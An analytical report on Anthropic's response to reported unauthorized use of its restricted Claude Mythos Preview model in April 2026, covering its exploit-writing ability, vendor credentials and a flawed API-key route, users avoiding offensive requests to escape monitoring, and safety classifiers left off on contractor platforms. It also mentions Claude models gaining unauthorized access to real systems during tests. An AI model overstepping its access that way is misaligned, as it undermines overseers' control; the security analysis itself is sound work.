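# Anthropic's response to the unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

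## The model, the restricted programme and the reported access

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and held back from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered it to selected organizations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important systems before models of similar ability became common. On April 21, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model without permission since launch day. Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. Any judgement of Anthropic's response depends first on what the model could do and how strong the evidence for the reported access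 is.

### What Mythos Preview could do

To attack a program, someone must find a vulnerability, a mistake in the code that gives an attacker an opening, and then write an exploit, an input or program that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's earlier models had become good at finding vulnerabilities but remained poor at exploiting them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post that Anthropic published on launch day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, on a set of Firefox vulnerabilities, all of which Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the team reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits, and in 29 further cases it gained control of the processor's registers, a substantial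 step toward a working exploit.

The same post describes a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects. The team ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-step scale, where the fifth step means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6's best result was a single crash at the third step. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten separate, fully patched targets.

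Using the model this way took little expertise. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it one evening for a way to run their own code on a remote machine and had a complete exploit by morning. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the network. On the day of the announcement, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities the model had found, so an outsider with the same model could in principle have looked for the rest.

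Those figures come from the model's developer, but outside testers broadly agree with them. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported an improvement over earlier models, most clearly in simulated attacks that take many stages to complete. The institute also found that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, a limit highlighted in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. In June the research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. Despite its limits, the model put writing exploits, the scarce part of the work, within reach of people who could not have done it themselves.

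In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) named concern about the model's ability to develop exploits as one of Anthropic's primary reasons for restricting the rollout. In internal testing, they were most concerned that the model could turn single vulnerabilities into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names Anthropic and eleven outside launch partners as participants. Seven of the partners were large technology companies (Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco), two were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and the other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations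 that build or maintain critical software, but did not publish the full list, as Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* pointed out. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Many partners had already been working with the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the programme.

Participants were to use the model for defence, for example to search their own code for vulnerabilities or to test their own networks by attacking them. Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block a model's most dangerous outputs, and it intended to test these on a less capable model. Until they existed, Anthropic guarded against misuse largely by choosing who could use the model. A small breach of the restriction therefore mattered more than it would have for an ordinary product,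 because anyone who got in without approval had passed the main barrier.

Anthropic's vendors also worked with its models. Like other AI companies, Anthropic pays these outside firms to do jobs such as testing models, whereas a Glasswing partner such as Cisco receives Mythos Preview to secure its own software. The vendors' workers, known as contractors, reach the models through the vendor environment, which consists of computer systems set up for that purpose.

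The reported route to Mythos ran through a contractor and involved no Glasswing partner. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, a Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, who was not surprised by the news. Lindner reasoned that thousands of people at some 40 companies probably had access, and that every added company made a leak more likely. This is sound as a general point about secrets, but it does not explain the April event as reported. If a partner had let the unauthorized users in, Anthropic could have responded by admitting fewer partners or supervising them more closely. A leak through a vendor calls for changes to the accounts that Anthropic gives its own suppliers, and cutting Glasswing even to three members would not have changed those accounts.

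### The Mercor breach

Part of the reported route leads back to an earlier security breach at Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported on April 2 that Mercor had confirmed the breach. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. The code stole login credentials from the companies that installed it. Security researchers caught it within hours, but Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected.

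A second group, the extortion gang Lapsus$, then published samples of Mercor's data and claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records. It was unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. Reports that it included information about customers' secret AI projects, the part relevant to Mythos Preview, were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote.

Meta, a Mercor customer, immediately paused its work with the company, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that the breach led to investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic. The second article appeared on April 4, so Anthropic had reason to think, three days before launching its most sensitive model, that outsiders might have information about its internal practices.

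### April 7 to April 21

Fortune had reported on Mythos before launch day, after a security lapse left details of the model in a publicly accessible database, so people who collect news of unreleased models knew what to look for. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the members of one private channel on Discord, a chat service, collected such news.

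On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, some members of the forum gained access to the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member had working credentials through a job at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It also reports that the group made an educated guess about the new model's network location, using details from the Mercor breach about how Anthropic had named and placed earlier models. The accounts describe no break-in to Anthropic's own systems and no sophisticated hacking.

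If this is right, the contractor had probably not been told where to find Mythos Preview, since people do not need to guess an address they have been given. The credentials still worked there, which would mean the vendor environment checked whether a user was a legitimate contractor but did not check, or did not properly check, whether that contractor was cleared for this model. Ram Varadarajan, the head of the security company Acalvio, made a similar complaint when he told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". Anthropic has not published the technical details that would settle the question.

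The group kept using the model regularly for the next two weeks. Reuters (2026), summarizing Bloomberg, wrote that this was "not for cybersecurity purposes", and Tech Brew mentions that the group built simple websites. The Next Web reports that the group said it was motivated by curiosity. SiliconANGLE writes that the users reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. The group could have had both motives, but only curiosity gives some reassurance about what it might have done once it felt safe.

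Bloomberg published its report on the evening of April 21, European time. The group still had access at that point, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the report, and a member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

### What rests on one source

Bloomberg based its story on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal, and on documentation its journalists had viewed. The articles in Fortune, SiliconANGLE, The Next Web and Tech Brew all rely on Bloomberg for the event itself, so their agreement is not further confirmation, and their differences come from paraphrase. The Next Web, for instance, attributes the guess to familiarity with Anthropic's naming habits and does not mention Mercor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* states that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor",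 which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. According to the fuller accounts, the Mercor data helped with the guess, while the contractor's credentials provided the access. None of these accounts names the contractor's employer, and the fact that information leaked from Mercor does not make it the vendor in question.

The unnamed person may also have had a stake in the matter. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, citing the news site TechCrunch, says that the group relied on the access of someone who works for a contractor and whom Bloomberg had interviewed. If this is the same person, Bloomberg's main witness took part in the events, and so would have first-hand knowledge but also a motive to describe the use as harmless.

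The group offered Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had a working connection to the model while the journalists watched, assuming they could tell Mythos Preview from another Claude model. The screenshots may support some of the earlier use, although the group chose which ones to show. Neither can establish how many people used the model, whether the first session took place on April 7, or how the group got in. They are even weaker evidence that no member ever asked for an exploit. Records of the requests sent to the model could answer that, and Anthropic, the vendor or both would hold any such records.

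Anthropic's own statement supports the general location, a vendor environment, though only as the content of a report under investigation.

### Using a model and stealing it

Nothing in the reporting indicates that a copy of Mythos Preview escaped, though the headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article says that users "leaked" the model. A language model consists of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, and these normally stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company. A user sends text to the server and gets text back. Glasswing participants also used Mythos Preview this way, and Anthropic's announcement lists its own interface and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the ways to reach it. By every account, the Discord group used the model the same way, but without permission.

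Unauthorized use over a network is easier to stop than use of copied weights. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on their own hardware indefinitely and try to strip out its safeguards, and the developer has no control over what they do. Network access depends on a server that somebody else operates. The operator can disable the account, close the route and, if it has kept logs, read what the users asked for, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given. If anyone in the group had obtained a working exploit during those two weeks, they could have kept it after losing access.

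### A yardstick for the response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance on handling cybersecurity incidents. It is the current version of SP 800-61, Revision 3, and replaced one from 2012. Its definition of an incident includes violations of security or acceptable-use policies, so the April access would qualify even if the group stole nothing and built only websites.

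The 2012 version described incident response as a four-phase cycle that a specialist team carried out, usually in a day or two. Nelson and colleagues consider this description out of date because recovery now often takes weeks or months. They group their recommendations under six broad functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation and the lessons an organization learns, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself and can overlap in time. Six practical tasks come from those last three functions.

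| Task | What the NIST guidance recommends | What that means for the April access |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitor systems, users and outside service providers for unauthorized activity; take reports from third parties seriously | Noticing that strangers were using Mythos Preview, or acting on a tip |
| Contain | Keep the incident from spreading | Disabling the credentials and closing the route |
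| Scope | Reconstruct the sequence of events; look for signs of intrusion on other possible targets as well as the known one | Finding out who used which models, from what date and for what |
| Notify | Inform affected third parties, regulators and others as law, contracts and the response plan require | Deciding what to tell the vendor, Glasswing partners and government users |
| Repair | Remove the way in and correct the underlying cause | Changing how contractors get permission to use a given model |
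| Report | Write an after-action report; explain to the public the steps taken to recover and prevent a repeat | Giving an account of what happened and what changed |

Some of these tasks conflict. An organization that cuts intruders off at once may lose the chance to learn what they were doing, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that some responders let an attacker continue under observation to gather evidence. They call this delay potentially dangerous and advise consulting lawyers first. They also say that determining an incident's scope is often among the hardest parts of the work, and they warn that a superficial search can leave an incident running on systems nobody checked. That warning is relevant here because of the claim about other unreleased models.

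The guidance recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose incidents, and that organizations include relevant suppliers in planning and carrying out a response. In a case that began in a vendor environment, some of the evidence may be on the vendor's machines, and Anthropic's ability to obtain it would depend on terms agreed long before April.

NIST's guidance has two limits as a standard for judging a private company. It is voluntary for organizations outside the US government, so departing from it is not in itself a breach of duty. Much of the work it recommends also happens out of public view. It recommends an after-action report but includes no recommendation to publish it, and it leaves the notification of business partners to law and contract. A company could complete most of the six tasks and leave almost no public trace, so silence is weak evidence that the work was not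 done, and outsiders have no way to confirm that it was.

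## What Anthropic said and what it confirmed

Anthropic's public account of the April access consists of one sentence and a short addition. On April 21 a spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview", allegedly through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic added that it had so far seen no evidence that the activity had affected its own systems or gone beyond the vendor environment. Journalists repeated the statement many times over the next few days, and some described a confirmed breach instead of an investigation.

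### Who received the statement

Anthropic gave the sentence directly to Bloomberg, according to Landymore, who covered the story for Futurism. TechCrunch, Reuters and AFP received it the same day. TechCrunch quoted it in *Unauthorized group has gained access to Anthropic’s exclusive cyber tool Mythos*, Kachwala (2026) quoted it for Reuters in *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* carries what the spokesperson told AFP.

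CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* paraphrases the reply Anthropic emailed to the network on April 22. Euronews' *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report* (Davies, 2026) quotes Anthropic's spokesperson directly, as do Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* and HackRead's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*. The quotations are identical apart from British spelling in two of the articles, so the spokesperson was evidently working from a prepared text.

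Most coverage paraphrased Anthropic's negative finding. Landymore reports that Anthropic had already included a negative finding in its reply to Bloomberg. Davies and HackRead both keep the word "currently", and CBS News uses "so far", so Anthropic was presenting the result as provisional.

Some details are less clearly attributed. AFP and CBS News report that a small number of outside vendors help Anthropic develop its models. Techopedia cites unnamed people who said the activity took place on an external development platform, not on Anthropic's production API, which customers' programs use to send requests to its models. *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*, a summary of AFP's story by the aggregator Particle.news, attributes a similar distinction to Anthropic itself, that the vendor environment was isolated and separate from the systems for paying customers.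 Because this is a summary of an agency story, it is weak evidence of Anthropic's exact wording.

On April 23 Fortune asked for comment and got no immediate reply, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

### The statement clause by clause

Anthropic said on April 21 that it was "investigating", but not who was running the inquiry or when it had begun. It also did not specify what it meant by "a report". Since Bloomberg obtained the sentence for its own coverage, the report was probably not the published article. It could have been what Bloomberg's journalists told the company when they asked for comment, or a warning from somebody else, such as the vendor. If Anthropic first heard of the access from a journalist, its monitoring had missed two weeks of regular use by strangers. The investigation might have been well advanced by the time the story came out if the vendor or Anthropic's own staff had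 reported the access earlier.

Anthropic's statement used the word "claiming" to attribute the use of Mythos Preview, the lack of authorization and the vendor route to the report, and confirmed none of them. If Anthropic had already found the group's sessions in its logs, it could accurately have written "investigating unauthorized access". Either it had not yet established that the access occurred, or it had and preferred not to say so.

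Anthropic mentioned only one model. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models, and Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied this.

The phrase "one of our third-party vendor environments" places the alleged route with a supplier rather than a Glasswing partner, and shows that Anthropic has several such environments. It does not identify the vendor or make clear who runs the systems. They could be computers that Anthropic operates for its vendors, or the vendors' own machines connected to Anthropic. AFP, summarizing Bloomberg, described a computer system "reserved for Anthropic's external vendors", which fits the first reading somewhat better.

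What the negative finding means depends on where that boundary lies. If the group used Mythos Preview as Bloomberg reported, servers running the model answered its requests for two weeks. Anthropic could still truthfully report no evidence of an impact on its systems if "systems" excludes those servers, or if "impact" means damage or intrusion rather than unauthorized use. Companies normally use both words in these ways. But the main danger with Mythos Preview was that the wrong people would use it, and neither reading of the finding addresses that danger. The finding's value also depends on how thoroughly Anthropic had searched.

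The last clause, on activity beyond the vendor environment, covers only whether the intruders moved from the vendor's systems into others, not what they did inside. EM360Tech, a business technology site, listed what remained unknown, including how long the access lasted, what the users asked the model to do and whether they saved or shared its answers. Anthropic did not say whether other outsiders had used the same route or whether the group could still log in. Anything the group learned from Mythos Preview had left the vendor environment without the group breaking into any other system.

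### How an investigation became a breach

Bloomberg stated the access as fact in its headline and, in the first sentence, attributed it to a person and to documentation its journalists had seen. It had grounds for this because the group had shown it the model working. Other outlets had only Bloomberg's account and Anthropic's statement. They could reasonably believe Bloomberg, but some attributed Bloomberg's claim to Anthropic.

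Kachwala's Reuters story attributed the report of the access to Bloomberg and the news of the investigation to Anthropic. AFP quoted Anthropic's statement accurately, but its opening sentence left out the words "a report claiming" and had the company saying that it was "investigating unauthorized access". Someone who read only that sentence would have thought that Anthropic had acknowledged the access. AFP also wrote that Bloomberg "first reported the probe", although Bloomberg had broken the news of the access itself.

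CBS News used the cautious phrase "possible breach" in its headline but was less careful in the article, which said Anthropic had not detected any breaches "outside of its vendor environment". That could be read to mean Anthropic had detected one inside. CBS News also dated the confirmation of the investigation to Wednesday, April 22, a day after other outlets had reported it. Euronews added Anthropic's comment to its story, but the article still opens by stating as fact that hackers had gained access to Mythos. SiliconANGLE kept closer to Anthropic's statement and described the company as investigating a report.

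A larger change came when the security site SC Media summarized a report by another, HackRead. HackRead had written that there was "currently no evidence" of an impact on Anthropic's systems or of activity beyond the vendor environment. SC Media instead wrote that no Anthropic systems were affected and that the breach "has been contained within the third-party vendor environment", and attributed both of these definite claims to an Anthropic spokesperson. By "contained", SC Media probably meant only that the activity had stayed in one place. But containment is also a task in incident response, so a security professional could easily have read the word as Anthropic's assurance that the problem was under control, which the company had not given.

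The CyberSec Guru's *Anthropic Mythos Breach* went furthest, describing reports, "cautiously confirmed by Anthropic", that an unauthorized group had gained working access. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organization's public database of AI incidents, states as fact that Mythos "has faced unauthorized access by hackers". The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views, but researchers who count AI incidents use databases of this kind.

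### Whether Anthropic ever confirmed the access

None of the April statements confirms that anyone used Mythos Preview without permission, and no later public remark by Anthropic or its executives appears to confirm it either. The company has since written about other security failures. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on August 31, 2026, acknowledges that Claude models had "gained unauthorized access to real computer systems" during tests and attributes this to a misconfiguration.

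In October, Anthropic had a legal reason to describe its risks because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counted about 94 pages of risks in its roughly 300-page prospectus. The warnings about misuse that Nolan quotes are general and include no admission about the unauthorized access in April. In them, Anthropic warned that outsiders could use its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and that some had already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks.

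Anthropic does not seem to have denied the access either. If it had checked its records and found no trace of the group, it would have had a strong commercial reason to say so, since customers, regulators and future shareholders were all paying attention. Together with the live demonstration to Bloomberg, the lack of a denial makes it likely that the access took place. That conclusion rests on Bloomberg's evidence and an inference from Anthropic's behaviour rather than on Anthropic's word.

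### The leaks of March

AFP counted the unauthorized access as Anthropic's third internal security issue in a month, according to Particle.news. Anthropic had been far more forthcoming about two leaks in March.

In the first incident, Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search, including the draft blog post that revealed Mythos. Fortune (2026) told the company what it had found and published the story on March 26. Anthropic acknowledged that it was testing a new model and described it as a "step change" in capability. MediaPost reports that the company blamed "human error" in the configuration of its content-management system, which it used to publish web pages. A spokesperson said the files were early drafts and did not involve the company's core infrastructure, AI systems, security architecture or custom
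 data.

The second leak came five days later, when Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in a routine update to Claude Code, its popular tool for programmers. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the tool's full source code, about 500,000 lines in some 1,900 files, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. Developers copied the code across the internet within hours. Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day and told Axios that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. It called the leak a "release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and promised measures to prevent a repeat.

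*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, suggested that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic disputed this, telling Fortune that nobody had bypassed them. In April, when headlines about a breach were multiplying, the company offered no comparable correction and gave no cause.

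The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic. In March anyone could open the leaked files, so Anthropic could not deny the leak. The mistakes were in settings and software that Anthropic controlled, so an engineer could have found the cause in an afternoon. In April the evidence for the access was an unnamed person's account and a demonstration to journalists, and some of the relevant records may have belonged to another company.

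The quick explanation of "human error" also leaves open why one person's slip could publish an entire codebase. Nolan notes that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, and that Anthropic had then removed the software and taken the code down. Much the same thing happened thirteen months later. Anthropic's readiness to name a cause in March shows that it could communicate quickly about its own visible mistakes, but it is poor evidence that the company had dealt with their underlying causes.

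### The case for saying little

A company has good reasons to keep quiet early in an investigation. If it announces on the first day that five people used its model, it may have to correct that to fifty a week later, and each correction damages trust more than a short delay would have.

Members of the group had reportedly avoided offensive tasks so as not to attract attention, so they had some idea that Anthropic might be watching. If Anthropic had published a detailed account of what it could see in its logs, they could have learned which traces to delete and which stories Anthropic could not disprove. Describing how they got in could have helped more people do the same if the address or the credentials still worked. Naming a vendor before the facts were clear might have damaged an innocent firm, or ended the cooperation Anthropic needed to get that firm's records.

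These arguments support withholding names, numbers and methods, but they are much weaker reasons for not confirming that the access had happened. The group knew it had used the model and had shown this to Bloomberg, so confirmation would have given it no useful information. Anthropic's lawyers may have seen a reason not to confirm it, since an admission can strengthen a customer's legal claim or start a deadline for notifying someone. That would explain the caution, but withholding confirmation for that reason would mainly benefit Anthropic.

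The arguments also weaken over time. A one-sentence account was reasonable on the evening of April 21, but it is too brief by December, when the vendor has presumably changed its credentials and the group has had months to delete whatever it wanted.

### Gruber's dilemma

John Gruber thought that Anthropic looked bad whatever the investigation found. In *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), posted on his technology blog Daring Fireball on April 23, he wrote that if Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed, the company had made a "colossal screw up". In that case, Gruber saw no reason to assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies did not have access too. If the access was "no big deal", he argued, Anthropic had been exaggerating the danger.

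A model can be dangerous even if these particular users did no harm with it. For Gruber's second possibility to hold, "no big deal" must mean that harm was unlikely, not just that none occurred. The group's simple websites are evidence about the group, not the model. The evidence about the model comes from tests by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, and the news from Discord didn't change those results. HackRead made a similar point when it wrote that "intent offers little reassurance" with a system of this kind. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, also treated the episode as a warning about the technology.

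This reply counters the charge of exaggeration, but it doesn't defend Anthropic's security record. If the outcome was harmless only because the people who got in were hobbyists, then Anthropic was lucky to avoid harm that its access controls should have prevented. Anyone who defends the danger claims this way has to accept Gruber's other conclusion, that the lapse was serious.

The dilemma is too crude to settle the separate question of how serious the failure was, because it treats danger as all or nothing. The test results put Mythos Preview somewhere in between, strong at writing exploits but unreliable against well-defended networks. That is enough to justify a restricted release and to make a two-week gap in the restriction a real failure, though perhaps not a "colossal" one if nobody used it for an attack.

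Gruber's inference that foreign intelligence services also had access, because hobbyists did, is a sound planning assumption but unproven. Needing a contractor's credentials would have kept out casual visitors, but it would have been a modest obstacle for an agency that routinely recruits insiders and steals passwords. Criminals also already had the material from the Mercor breach that reportedly helped the group guess the model's address. Gruber also treated it as settled that the group regularly used other unreleased Claude models. Bloomberg's source said so, but Anthropic has never addressed the claim, and without it the case for general sloppiness is somewhat weaker.

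Tim Mackey, head of software supply chain risk strategy at the security company Black Duck, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos was "effectively a challenge", comparable to a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers compete to break into a system. Telling the world that a model is too dangerous to release gives people a reason to try to reach it. Anthropic's warnings may well have been accurate, but they raised the standard of security it needed from the first day, including at its vendors. Anthropic's statement refers only to "the reported activity", so it leaves open whether anyone more capable than the Discord group also tried to reach the model.

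## Stopping the access and finding out how far it went

In its April statements, Anthropic did not make clear whether it had ended the access. It gave a fuller account on August 14 in its Risk Report, one of a series assessing the dangers of its own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic received an outside tip in April. It then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers help produce training data, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the string of characters a program sends with each request to show that it may use a model. The contractors had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

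This incident is very probably the Discord group's access, though The Next Web does not connect the two. Bloomberg's source and Anthropic both described people with vendor jobs using Mythos Preview without permission for about two weeks, and the dates and the outside tip also match. If so, Anthropic did eventually confirm the access, four months late and deep in its long Risk Report. Most coverage of the report led with Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models.

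The two accounts differ on the method. Bloomberg's source described one contractor's credentials and a guess at the model's address, while Anthropic described a flaw and a key. The guess may have led the group to the flaw, or the source may have simplified the story. If the accounts describe separate events, outsiders reached Mythos Preview through vendors twice in one month, and Anthropic has explained only one.

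### Ending the access

Anthropic had to find the key and cancel it, which would have stopped the requests at once. It also had to repair the flaw, because the contractors could otherwise have obtained another key. Anthropic presumably cancelled the key within the 90 minutes and repaired the flaw later that day.

Acting this fast can destroy evidence, but Anthropic probably lost little of it, because the operator of a hosted model can keep a copy of past requests even after the intruder is gone.

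The 90-minute figure comes from Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect some of Anthropic's directors, can demand an outside audit of the Risk Report, but it had not done so at the time of The Next Web's report. Anthropic contained the access quickly once it knew, but it did not detect the access until someone else pointed it out, and the 90 minutes are counted from then. If Mythos Preview was exposed for fourteen days, 90 minutes is less than half of one percent of that time.

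On April 23, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in Fortune that the group "still has access". The article credits this to Bloomberg's April 21 report, so it isn't evidence that the group still had access on April 23. Anthropic was already answering journalists' questions on April 21. If Anthropic's account is right and concerns the same event, the group lost this route by that night at the latest, more than a day before Fortune's article appeared. It may have lost the route before Bloomberg published, if Bloomberg's request for comment was the tip.

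The same timing suggests that Anthropic's wording was too tentative. On April 22 the company was still telling reporters by email that it was investigating "a report claiming" unauthorized access. By then it had presumably found and cancelled the key, and so knew the access was real.

No one has published the date of the first unauthorized request to any model. According to Bloomberg's source, the group first gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7. Anthropic's route was open for several weeks, but Mythos Preview was reachable through it for only about two of them. The flaw therefore seems to have existed before the launch, and to have exposed Mythos Preview once Anthropic made it available on the affected systems.

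### Shared accounts and API keys

In April, HackRead alone reported that unauthorized users had exploited the shared accounts and API keys of vendors with access for penetration testing (testing a system's security by attacking it). On its own, the claim was weak, because HackRead attributed it only to "the report", apparently Bloomberg's, and SiliconANGLE and other outlets that summarized Bloomberg at length do not mention it.

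Anthropic's August account supports only the part about the API key. Data labelling is different work from penetration testing, and a key obtained through a flaw is different from a shared account.

The clean-up was harder if a whole team shared one account than if someone stole a single key, which is much simpler to cancel. With a shared account, the operator can see what the account did but not which person did it, and cancelling it locks out everyone who was using it properly. The operator must then issue separate credentials to each person and cancel the old ones everywhere, including in any program that stores them.

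An API key has a similar weakness, though, because it works for whoever holds it. A contractor could have pasted one into a private Discord channel, and every member's requests would then have carried the same identifier. Anthropic counted "a few" contractors, and Bloomberg's source described a handful of forum users. Those could be the same people, or the contractors could have let others in. IP addresses and request timing might help tell users apart, but they would be less useful if users shared a connection.

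It is unknown whether Anthropic replaced any other vendor credentials. If the flaw let people obtain keys they should not have had, the cautious course was to cancel every key issued through the affected system while the flaw existed, since some might have leaked unnoticed. That would have interrupted a lot of legitimate work.

### Searching the records

Anthropic needed records of the group's requests to find out what the group did. The Risk Report is good evidence that Anthropic had such records for its vendors' ordinary traffic, because Anthropic had to search them for another reason.

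Anthropic runs classifiers, automated filters that block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", in Anthropic's words. About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and produced around 133 million exchanges. The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview took place on the same platforms, also without these filters.

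The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could later run another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message that people had sent in the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

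This review shows that Anthropic could search nearly a year of past vendor traffic, but it does not establish what the Discord group did. The search was for biology content, whereas the main danger with Mythos Preview was that someone would ask for an exploit. It is also unclear whether requests made with the contractors' key were stored with conversations on the platform.

Searching for one key's activity is far easier. At the average rate, the feedback platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day, or between five and six million in two weeks. By comparison, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts in its later review of the July test incidents (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Once Anthropic knew the key, it could have looked only at requests that carried it. A few people working for two weeks might make several thousand requests, which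 a small team could read.

Anthropic has probably known for months what the group asked the models to do. The Next Web's account of the Risk Report identifies systems the contractors did not reach, but it doesn't describe what they used the models for.

### The claim that the group avoided security work

The public description of the group's activity still comes from Bloomberg's source. The group reportedly feared detection and apparently believed that someone would notice a request for an exploit. This makes the claim that it avoided security work a little more believable, since even a reckless user would have had a reason to hold back. It also suggests that Anthropic's monitoring deterred people without catching them. The group may have overestimated the risk of being caught, given that the biological filters on the same platforms were neither blocking requests nor recording what they flagged.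 Whether Anthropic's cybersecurity filters had the same fault is unknown.

Checking the claim against the records would take some judgement, because a request to "look for bugs in this code" is routine for a programmer but is also how a search for vulnerabilities begins. A reviewer would have to look at whose code it was, whether the user went on to ask for a working attack, and how the model replied. Reading only the users' messages would not be enough, because Mythos Preview is so good at exploits that a short, innocent-looking request could produce a dangerous answer.

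### Should Anthropic have noticed?

In *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, an article for The Verge, Hart (2026) reported security researcher Lukasz Olejnik's view that Anthropic can "log and track model use", which should make it possible to stop unauthorized access, especially during such a limited rollout. Olejnik called the failure "entirely imaginable" and said the security industry had been dealing with failures of the same kind for twenty years. Hart added that the Mercor breach should have put Anthropic on guard.

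Anthropic's August account strengthens this criticism. The company acted on an outside tip, so its own monitoring had missed the access. It found and stopped the activity within 90 minutes of the tip, so the evidence must have been fairly easy to find once someone looked, unless the tip was very detailed.

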